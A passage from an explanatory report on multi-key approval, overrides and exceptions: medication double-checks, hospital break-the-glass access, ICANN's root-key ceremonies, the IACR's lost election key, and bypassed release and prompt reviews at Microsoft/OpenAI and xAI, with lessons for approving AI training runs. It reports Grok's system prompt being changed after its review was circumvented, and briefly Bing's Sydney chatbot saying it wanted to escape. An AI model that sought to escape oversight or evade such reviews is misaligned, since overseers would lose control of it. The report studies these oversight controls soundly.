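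Where the hospital required a check, double-checking made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, after adjustment for differences in patients, nurses and working conditions. But the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, partly because so few doses went without a check, so a modest benefit is still possible. The observers saw only 43 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

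The optional checks did better. When nurses chose to double-check, the odds of an error were 29% lower, mainly because there were fewer dose errors. Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which suggests they asked when they felt unsure. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they were not multitasking, so calmer conditions could explain some of the difference. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could not measure everything that leads a nurse to ask for help.

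### Why nurses share the answer

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or A$2.7 million a year. Nearly all of these checks were primed, and a fully independent calculation would presumably take longer.

In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that obstacles to double-checking included lack of time, interruptions, crowded medicine rooms and having no colleague free to help. Nurses also skipped checks when they thought the risk was low. Zhao and colleagues see this partly as a reasonable response to competing demands, and argue that hospitals need to redesign the work rather than simply insist on the rule.

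In Sydney, the odds that nurses did a required double check were 28% lower when they used the electronic medication system than when they used paper charts. The researchers suggested this was because two nurses had to log in to record the check, which took longer than signing a chart.

Even with plenty of time, each nurse may rely on the other to catch a mistake, and a junior nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior one. In one simulation, some second nurses rushed or wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced concerns.

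Zhao and colleagues found that barcode-based audits could improve compliance, as could training combined with visual reminders and co-signing tools. But few studies had tested such measures, and researchers often count a documented second check as compliance. A hospital could therefore raise its measured compliance by collecting more signatures without making the checks more independent.

A cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double checks after staff came to regard them as a "ritualistic chant" and an attempt to restore independence failed. Reported errors then fell from between six and eight a year to four. This is weak evidence that the checks had been useless, because incident reports miss most errors.

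### The case for a careful check

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. It rated three studies as good quality. One, from Finland, linked double-checking to 56% lower odds of an error, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the second check was independent of the first.

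The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce, but still recommended independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. The objection is reasonable, because a study of primed or undefined checks cannot show that independent ones fail.

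The most direct support comes from a simulation that Koyama and colleagues rated as good, though it was too small to settle the matter. Researchers assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to use either a single or a double check, and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. In the double-check group, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. Independent checks also caught both errors more often than primed ones.

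However, the double-checking nurses gave insulin and the others gave midazolam, a sedative, so some of the gap may reflect the extra care nurses take with insulin. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

The two hospital trials in the review have other weaknesses. In 1992, researchers compared single and double checks for about 129,000 doses on wards for older patients. They found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. They counted errors using charts and voluntary incident reports, which probably missed most of them. In Sydney, where observers watched and the definition of an error was broad, the error rate for required checks was more than 200 times as high.

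A 2016 trial of double-checking covered 5,238 insulin injections. The apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many injections. The double-checking group also reported its own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the other group's records for errors. This difference would have made double-checking look better than it was.

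Evidence from pharmacies provides some further support for ISMP's view. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions describes studies of community pharmacies in which 2.6% to 4.2% of double checks found a mistake, and roughly half of those mistakes could have mattered. But these figures leave out mistakes the second checkers missed, and the first person might have worked more carefully without a second check to rely on.

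Later research is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking. Observers in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, the typical participant performed only one of the seven parts of a double check.

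ISMP's advice to check selectively is hard to test with surveys. *Medical error in neonatal units* covers 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies. At least five errors a year were reported by 24 of the 34 units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs, 8 of the 30 where a second nurse checked every drug, and 9 of the 24 with no second check. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so these figures are weak evidence for checking every drug. Units that already had many errors may have introduced checks for the riskiest drugs, or some units may report more of their mistakes.

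A second person who starts from scratch probably catches some errors that the first person misses, although the best direct evidence is one small simulation. There is much stronger evidence that hospital staff rarely check this way even when a policy requires it.

### Emergency access to patient records

Strategic Air Command worried that a lock would stop a missile when it was needed, and hospitals have the same worry about patient records. Staff should see only the records they need for their work, but a doctor treating an unconscious patient cannot wait for permission. Most electronic record systems therefore have a "break-the-glass" function, named after the glass over a fire alarm, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*. Staff can authorise themselves, usually by giving a reason, and the system logs the access. In effect,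 the hospital gives up prior approval and relies on later review.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a Norwegian hospital system and concluded that staff used exceptions to the access rules too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. According to the summary of the Norwegian figures in the later paper on security practice, staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of some 100,000 patient records, and around 45% of users had done so.

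Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to search the log for misuse because it was enormous and many of the reasons given for access were preset phrases or uninformative. To decide whether a doctor had a good reason to open a record, a reviewer needs to know what the doctor was doing for that patient at the time. If the log doesn't include this, the reviewer has to find it out separately for each entry.

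Eight years later, Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, found similar problems at four large hospital trusts. Its auditors watched staff use the record systems in 16 departments in the spring of 2014 for the report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* ("Management and control of access to health information in electronic patient records"). Every system accepted any word, or even a single character, as a reason for exceptional access. Staff also said the preset reasons did not fit their work well.

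Oslo University Hospital told the auditors that staff looked at its patient records more than 100 million times a year, counting ordinary access as well as exceptions. At ten seconds per look-up, checking a year's log would take about 170 people working full time. The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim estimated that it did about ten a year.

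Most of the departments did not know how to obtain the logs. All four trusts admitted that their methods were unsuited to finding staff who snooped in records. St. Olavs had learned of its known cases through specific suspicions and tips from patients.

Helse Bergen, a Norwegian hospital trust, had an emergency access route that usually only doctors could use, separate from the exception that staff used for more ordinary needs. It reviewed the emergency route's log every month but checked other access only sporadically. The monthly review was presumably practical because the emergency route had fewer users.

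### How the exception became the normal route

The Norwegian rules explain much of the volume. Normal access covered patients under active treatment in the employee's own area. To open the record of someone who had not yet been admitted, was on another ward or had gone home, staff generally had to use "actualised" access, which required them to give a reason. None of these situations is an emergency. For example, a doctor preparing for next week's operations has to read the records of patients who are still at home.

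Suppose that doctor has 20 records to read. Normal access blocks all 20, while the exception takes a few seconds and lets the doctor type a full stop as the reason. The doctor uses it 20 times, nobody asks why, and new colleagues learn to do the same. Because everyone can get their work done, managers hear few complaints and have little reason to fix the normal rules. Anyone looking for a snooper has 20 more harmless entries to review.

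At two of the trusts, the preset reason a user chose determined which parts of the record opened. Someone who needed a particular document therefore had an incentive to choose the reason that would open it, whether or not that reason was true.

Hospitals can reduce the need for exceptions by changing the normal rules. Helse Bergen said it allowed normal access from seven days before an appointment until 60 days afterwards, which would let doctors prepare for the coming week's appointments. However, staff in its mental health and addiction services told the auditors they still had to use the exception before an appointment, so the trust's managers evidently did not know how the system worked in those departments.

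Widening normal access too far avoids exceptions mainly by removing the restriction. St. Olavs, for example, gave many employees broad access to both physical and mental health records, and some of them did not know they had it. In three of the four Oslo departments, the auditors heard that staff had got around the rules by borrowing one another's logins, which also makes the log unreliable as a record of who opened what.

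Hospitals can use the log to find where the rules need to change. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons were a useful starting point for working out how to meet staff's needs without exceptions. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, proposes tying access to the process of care, so that a referral or a planned operation, for example, could give the staff involved access to the relevant record.

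The four trusts hoped that software would find suspicious access by looking for unusual patterns. That could help with the volume, but the software needs reliable examples of normal behaviour to learn from. If staff routinely use the exception, its use is weak evidence of snooping.

### What changes when the decision is rare

Some of the nurses' difficulties should not apply to an AI company, because it has far fewer frontier training runs to approve. Nurses at the Sydney hospital had to double-check more than 1,200 doses a day. A company that starts a few frontier runs a year can afford to have a second team spend a week checking each one, because that costs little compared with running thousands of chips for months. The approvers are also less likely to fall into a routine.

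Priming and deference can affect even a decision people make only once a year. OpenAI's guidelines call for a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. If the dissenter reads the training team's estimate first, it primes their own. The dissenter could avoid this by estimating the risk from the underlying evidence and recording that estimate before seeing the team's conclusion. A junior employee may still be reluctant to contradict a head of research.

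Two nurses can also check their answers against a correct dose, but nobody can calculate the risk of a training run that precisely. Two careful reviewers may reach very different estimates without either making a mistake. The company would need to decide in advance how to handle such disagreements, or it will probably use the more senior reviewer's estimate.

Checks that happen rarely are also harder to evaluate. A company with five frontier runs a year would need about a thousand years to observe as many decisions as the Sydney researchers did. It would learn more by planting errors in practice cases, as in the nursing simulation, and seeing whether reviewers find them.

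The lessons about overrides depend on how many jobs the approval system covers. Someone can read every override in full if the system covers only the start of frontier runs. But if it covers all research jobs, and staff start 500 a day and override the rule for 5% of them, there will be about 9,000 overrides a year. Even one frontier run can produce many requests, because hardware fails and engineers restart the job from a saved copy. If each restart needs new signatures, even at three in the morning, engineers will soon treat the emergency route as the normal one, so override rules have to allow for routine restarts.

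## Internet root keys and a cryptographers' election: lost keys and exceptions made in public

Hospitals let staff override access rules because a locked record can harm a patient. Any multi-key rule carries a similar danger, since the keyholders may be unable to bring enough keys together. This nearly happened twice in 2020 to the organisation that signs the root of the internet's naming system, and in 2025 an association of cryptographers locked itself out of its own election. Both organisations then relaxed a rule and publicly explained why.

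### What the root key does

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An attacker who forges DNS answers can send people to the wrong site. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, lets resolvers, the computers that look up names, detect forgeries by checking digital signatures. Keys higher in the hierarchy authenticate those below them, starting with a single key at the top, the root key signing key (KSK).

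ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, manages the KSK through its IANA team. About four times a year, IANA uses the KSK at a "key signing ceremony" to sign the working keys for the next quarter. The company Verisign uses those working keys to sign the root zone, the list at the top of the naming system.

The signatures expire, so IANA cannot postpone a ceremony forever. If it waited too long, resolvers that check signatures would reject answers whose signatures had expired, and many people would be unable to reach websites.

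### Who has to take part

IANA keeps copies of the KSK at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The copies are inside hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that can sign with a key without releasing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access to them among several roles:

- A ceremony administrator runs the ceremony and internal witnesses attest that it followed the procedure. None of them may enter the ceremony room alone.
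- One safe controller knows the combination to the safe that holds the HSMs. Another knows the combination to a second safe, which holds safe deposit boxes. Nobody may do both jobs.
- Seven "crypto officers" at each site each have the key to one box, which contains the credentials for operating an HSM. The box also needs a second key, held by the administrator. The officers are volunteers from the technical community who do not work for ICANN or Verisign.

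Signing requires three of the seven officers and at least nine people in all. Outside witnesses, including an auditor, may watch but have no keys.

Everyone follows a script that lists each step, and IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the recordings and software. The participants also check what they are about to sign. For example, a Verisign representative they know can read the request's hash, a short fingerprint, over a loudspeaker. Bybit's executives had no second source to check against. If something departs from the script, the administrator consults an internal witness, decides what to do and documents the "exception".

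But the three officers do not have an absolute veto. Staff may force open a deposit box if its key is unavailable, and ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) explain that the sites were designed to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, wrote in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace a KSK it knows is compromised. Drilling into a box is slow and hard to hide, like cutting open the safe on a missile submarine.

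### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff were upgrading locks when one of the safes would not open. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. The team had to consider whether the controller had made a mistake, and knew that the lock imposed longer waits after repeated failures.

Davies postponed the ceremony. He reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that he had briefed the community volunteers on the fault and the proposed repair before work began. A locksmith then drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off some of the lock's defences. The officers had flights home soon, and if too many had left, IANA would have had an open safe but too few officers to hold the ceremony.

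The safe opened on February 15, and IANA held the ceremony that weekend with the normal quorum. It was the first delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). IANA could wait because nobody needed the new signatures until April, and it also had the Virginia site to fall back on. Having seven officers protected IANA if some were absent, but more officers would not have helped with a jammed door that they all depended on.

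### The ceremony without its keyholders

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on April 23, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 31, Davies wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. IANA had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion harder, but this now made them difficult to assemble.

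The sites' design allowed for ceremonies without the officers, but Davies later said that nobody had defined well when to use that provision. ICANN therefore drew up four options and specified who could move from one to the next:

- **Option A:** hold the ceremony as planned.
- **Option B:** use only officers based in the United States. Culpeper had exactly three, so one illness would have broken the quorum. Davies could decide to move to this option.
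- **Option C:** use only staff based in Los Angeles, at the El Segundo site. ICANN's president could choose this if option B could not go ahead by May 8.
- **Option D:** stop signing the root zone and ask operators worldwide to switch off their signature checks. Only ICANN's board could choose this, if option C had not worked by June 19.

ICANN faced deadlines because the signatures would have run out in July. An internal ICANN committee changed the written rules on April 6 to permit the plan, and the board members present approved it unanimously ten days later. ICANN consulted the volunteers, the auditor, Verisign, suppliers and network operators, but none of them had a formal vote on relaxing a rule that existed partly to restrain ICANN.

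Some outsiders objected. Myasoedov (2020) warned on the mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. IANA replied that trust should rest on several overlapping controls and not critically on the volunteers. This describes the design fairly, but it also implies that the volunteers' keys matter less than an outsider might assume.

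APNIC's *The best laid plans…* (2020) predicted in March that ICANN staff would break into the deposit boxes. Instead, four officers sent their keys to four different staff members, one more key than the quorum required. This was better than breaking into the boxes, because each officer still had to agree to hand over a key. Officers could not have stopped the ceremony for good by refusing, but if fewer than three had sent keys, ICANN would have had to break open at least one box in front of an audience.

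| Normal practice | What changed in April 2020 | What compensated for it |
|---|---|---|
| Three officers attend with their keys | No officer attended | Officers watched their sealed bags being opened and could interrupt over a private video call |
| An outside auditor is in the room | The auditor watched remotely | ICANN published the audit footage and logs |
| Each ceremony signs for three months | Staff signed for nine months | ICANN stored the extra signatures and released them quarterly |

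The officers had wrapped their keys in opaque material before sealing them in tamper-evident bags, presumably so that nobody could copy a key by looking at it. IANA also shortened the agenda by postponing the replacement of two volunteers and the installation of a new HSM. ICANN's *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19* lists seven people on site, all of whom worked for ICANN or its affiliate.

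Anyone can still examine what they did. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) provides the planned script, the annotated version, a question-and-answer document about the changes, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and the software used.

These measures made misconduct easier to detect but were less able to prevent it than the usual arrangement. An officer on a video call can object but cannot withhold a key by leaving with it. Signing for nine months at once also removed two later chances for officers to refuse. There is no sign that anyone misused the KSK or tried to, so the episode does not show how the reduced controls would have held up against an insider.

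### Ending the exception and changing the key

Even a well-documented exception can last much longer than its planners expect. ICANN had hoped to resume normal ceremonies in 2021, but face-to-face ceremonies returned only in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group.

IANA also turned its improvised solution into a standing procedure. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) requires staff to try to reschedule first if officers cannot attend. If the signatures would expire before a new date, staff may use keys that the officers have sent by courier or, failing that, drill the boxes open, and they must film the event. Once enough officers can attend again, IANA must hold an extra ceremony with them and issue new box keys.

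The pandemic also delayed the replacement of the KSK itself, which IANA had planned for 2021. Unlike signing, the replacement could be postponed. IANA generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life, and generated another in 2024.

The change finally took place on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA is due to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

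IANA can replace a compromised key, but the process is slow, which weakens the argument that detection is enough. IANA published the new key 21 months before using it, and resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key. An emergency replacement would have to be much faster and would risk cutting off resolvers that did not yet trust the new key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a partial remedy, which is to publish each future key about two years early so that IANA can switch sooner if it needs to.

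### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its leaders with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. In 2025 three trustees each held part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three parts. The association wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or learn the result.

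One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his private key. IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and announced on November 21 that nobody could recover the result. It pointed members to the public election page, which showed that two trustees had uploaded their parts and the third had not.

The association declared the election void and scheduled a new one from November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It said it would move to a 2-of-3 rule and give trustees a written procedure to follow before and during an election. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

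As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Under the 3 of 3 rule, a single lost key was enough to make an election fail. If each trustee independently had a one in fifty chance of losing a key, about 6% of elections would fail under that rule, compared with about 0.1% under a 2 of 3 rule.

Under the new rule, two trustees can do what the old rule was meant to prevent. The risk depends on how independent they are. IACR's October 2025 board minutes list Yung as a director and Abdalla as president, so both the old trustee and the new one came from the association's leadership. Trustees from outside the board would make the lower quorum safer.

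The association could also have kept the 3 of 3 rule and had each trustee store a sealed spare key. IANA similarly gives each crypto officer two keys to their deposit box. A spare gives a thief a second target, but two trustees still can't act without the third.

Lost keys are a stronger reason to lower the quorum for an election than for a training run. Members had already encrypted their votes so that only those three keys could open them, and a new trustee could not have decrypted them. An AI company can replace a lost key and ask the approver to sign again. It needs a well-guarded procedure for replacing keys, because anyone who can issue them freely can issue enough to make a quorum.

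### Time, money and secrecy

ICANN temporarily dropped the requirement that officers be present, but still used credentials from at least three of them. The IACR reduced the number of trustees who had to agree. Unlike ICANN, the IACR had no emergency procedure, so it had to ask its members to vote again. A new vote was the right outcome for a secret ballot, because any way around the missing trustee would have let the other two read the votes.

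Both had time to do this properly. ICANN had about three months to consider its options, while Citibank's staff completed their reviews and released the Revlon payment in little more than 15 minutes. ICANN's decision-makers also had no obvious financial interest in the ceremony's date, so outsiders had little reason to suspect another motive when they said that the pandemic had forced the decision. An AI executive who waives a signature to keep a training run on schedule may be just as honest, but would benefit from the run, so a public explanation alone would be less convincing.

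Although little money was at stake, ICANN expected DNS failures around the world in July 2020 if no ceremony took place, which was a strong argument for making an exception. Blocking a training run can be very expensive, but it does not break a service that people already depend on. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that even a company under competitive pressure can wait if its leaders think the reason is good enough.

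Openness was also unusually easy for ICANN, because its signing software was already open source and the keys it signs are public. A training run's safety case may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A company could disclose an exception and the reason for it, but outsiders would need to see the confidential evidence to judge whether the exception was safe.

AI companies have one of ICANN's advantages, time to prepare, because they plan frontier runs well in advance. They could agree on fallback approvers and deadlines before anyone is ill or unreachable. Approvers would have much less time to decide whether to resume a run after an alert, because thousands of chips would sit idle while they deliberated.

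## Release and change reviews bypassed at AI companies

ICANN told outsiders about its exceptions before it made them. An OpenAI director, by contrast, learned informally, after a board meeting, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public without the review the two companies had agreed on. Twice in 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval.

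### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and uses its models in products such as the search engine Bing. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the process to the British government ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit:

1. The companies agree on capability thresholds. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or before it goes into another product.
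2. Staff write up how they have identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including any attempts to make it misbehave and any tests by outsiders.
3. The board reviews this material and looks into what the model can do.
4. Microsoft then carries out its own safety review of the product that will contain the model.

The board was a form of multi-key approval with keyholders from two companies. But Microsoft's description of it includes no voting rule and no mechanism that would physically stop either company from releasing a model the board had not seen. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft ran Bing, so Microsoft could probably put a model in front of users without anyone at OpenAI doing anything.

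### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft quietly tested the model on Bing users in India without clearance from its joint board with OpenAI, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

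Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Campbell said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

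Microsoft's account of its tests in India changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true of how the tests began, but it leaves out which model Microsoft was using two years later. Frank Shaw, another spokesperson, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Its 2023 description of the joint board lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed, but the passage does not mention India, and the review could have come after the test.

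It is less clear what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership when it went ahead. Both could be true if staff objected to a proposal and Microsoft then ran the test without telling OpenAI's leadership. But the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. If he did, both companies ignored a rule they had written together. Otherwise, OpenAI's members of the board had no say because Microsoft didn't ask them, and they had no way to refuse.

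The test may also have produced warnings that nobody used. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its new Bing, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about Sydney in November 2022. Microsoft had been testing several models there, so the complaint may not have been about GPT-4. Even so, a board that knew about the test could have asked for users' complaints before it considered the wider release.

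thezvi argues that the breach was serious because text about Sydney entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. This seems a weak reason to blame the Indian test in particular. Sydney became famous through the public launch in 2023, and most of that text would exist even if Microsoft had never run the test. Campbell's reason is better. A company cannot know in advance which skipped review will be the one that mattered.

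### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board of directors sat above the joint safety board and could dismiss the chief executive, but it relied largely on him to learn what the safety board had decided.

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives this account, summarising a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It adds that Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test either. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it at the meeting, according to The New Yorker.

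Catching the two omissions would have taken different checks. Toner could discover the missing approvals by comparing Altman's statement with the safety board's records. She could not have found the Indian test that way, because Microsoft never submitted it. Someone would have had to compare the models in public use with the approvals, the kind of check that Punjab National Bank neglected.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Fortune (2024) acknowledged that her remarks could be dismissed as "sour grapes", since she had helped to remove Altman in November 2023 and lost her seat when he returned. But Fortune gave her remarks more weight because Jan Leike, who had just left a senior safety job at OpenAI, had complained that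 safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's complaint supports the view that safety had low priority, but it isn't evidence about what Altman told the directors.

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's new board, responded to Toner by pointing to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. That conclusion is consistent with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports approvals without believing that any particular product is unsafe. In a recorded deposition played at the 2026 trial, McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported.

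### The model that supposedly needed no review

In the Indian case, Microsoft did not ask for approval. The trial also covered a dispute inside OpenAI over whether a model needed approval.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that the jury saw on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*; Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure that the board reviewed the model.

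According to thezvi's summary of earlier reporting by Hagey, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In that account, OpenAI's head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

There was a case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. The safety board had already reviewed GPT-4, and if every minor variant needed a full review, staff would spend much of their time on models that posed no new risk. thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, calls skipping the board for GPT-4 Turbo "not crazy" and objects only to misreporting the lawyer's opinion. But a new version can have new abilities, and the people who most want to release it are badly placed to judge whether it does.

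Anyone who can decide that a review does not apply can, in effect, give approval alone. Suppose one executive decides which models go to the board and wrongly exempts one dangerous model in five, and the board wrongly approves one in a hundred of the dangerous models it reviews. Then 20.8% of dangerous models get through. Making the board ten times as reliable lowers that share only to 20.1%.

It was also odd to ask a lawyer. Kwon could say whether the agreement with Microsoft required a review, but a model that falls outside the agreement's wording can still be dangerous. Capability thresholds are supposed to address this, but they help only if someone other than the team seeking release measures the model against them.

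Murati's check worked because she asked the person whose opinion Altman had cited, which took very little effort. But it depended on a senior executive being suspicious enough to ask. A junior manager who got the same message from the chief executive might well have released the model.

### How far to trust the testimony

Murati testified under oath, so she risked prosecution if she lied. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which might give her a motive to damage OpenAI. But her other testimony was not all hostile. She said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

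There are also fewer independent witnesses than the number of reports suggests. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who gathered examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty for the directors, relied heavily on screenshots from Murati. thezvi infers that Murati was probably a source for Hagey as well, so much of the published case about the lawyer's opinion may come from her. Murati's answer in court was also about her own understanding, and it doesn't rule out that Altman misremembered or misread something Kwon told him.

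Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He asked David Schizer about this, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his answer does not support the claim that there was no review. Murati is the better source on whether the review took place, because she says she arranged it.

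Testifying on May 12, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and described himself as honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His denial addressed the general accusation but doesn't explain the disagreement with Kwon. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a top competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

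The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board. The judge had said the trial was about breach of charitable trust and "not a trial on the safety of AI" (Local News Matters, *Musk v. Altman*).

### Grok's instructions

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. A year earlier, xAI had admitted that someone had bypassed its review process.

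Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it in a post. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. A new prompt changes the chatbot's behaviour at once, without retraining, and one person can write it in a minute.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began responding to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white farmers are victims of an extermination campaign. xAI said on X the next day that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

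xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got around the review. It did promise measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that at least one employee could. Either the review was a rule that staff were supposed to follow, with nothing in the software to enforce it, or the software enforced the rule and somebody had the access to bypass it. The first would call for a technical block, and the second for fewer people with special access.

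This was the second such change in three months. In February, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI removed it after users complained. Babuschkin blamed the employee, who had come from OpenAI and, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

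That explanation overlooks the fact that one well-meaning person could alter what Grok told the public about the company's owner. If xAI had no review in February, the incident was a good reason to introduce one. If it already had one, the same control failed twice. A second reviewer should catch the errors a new employee makes through unfamiliarity with the culture.

Users discovered both changes before xAI announced anything. In February they got Grok to show them its prompt, and in May they noticed that its answers were obviously strange. Neither would help much in catching a subtler edit, such as an instruction to be slightly kinder to one politician, which might have stayed in place for months.

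### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI promised three things in May 2025. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

xAI kept its first promise by publishing the prompts that week, and it was still posting changes in July. Publication lets outsiders object to the instructions they can see, but they cannot confirm that the published text is all Grok receives.

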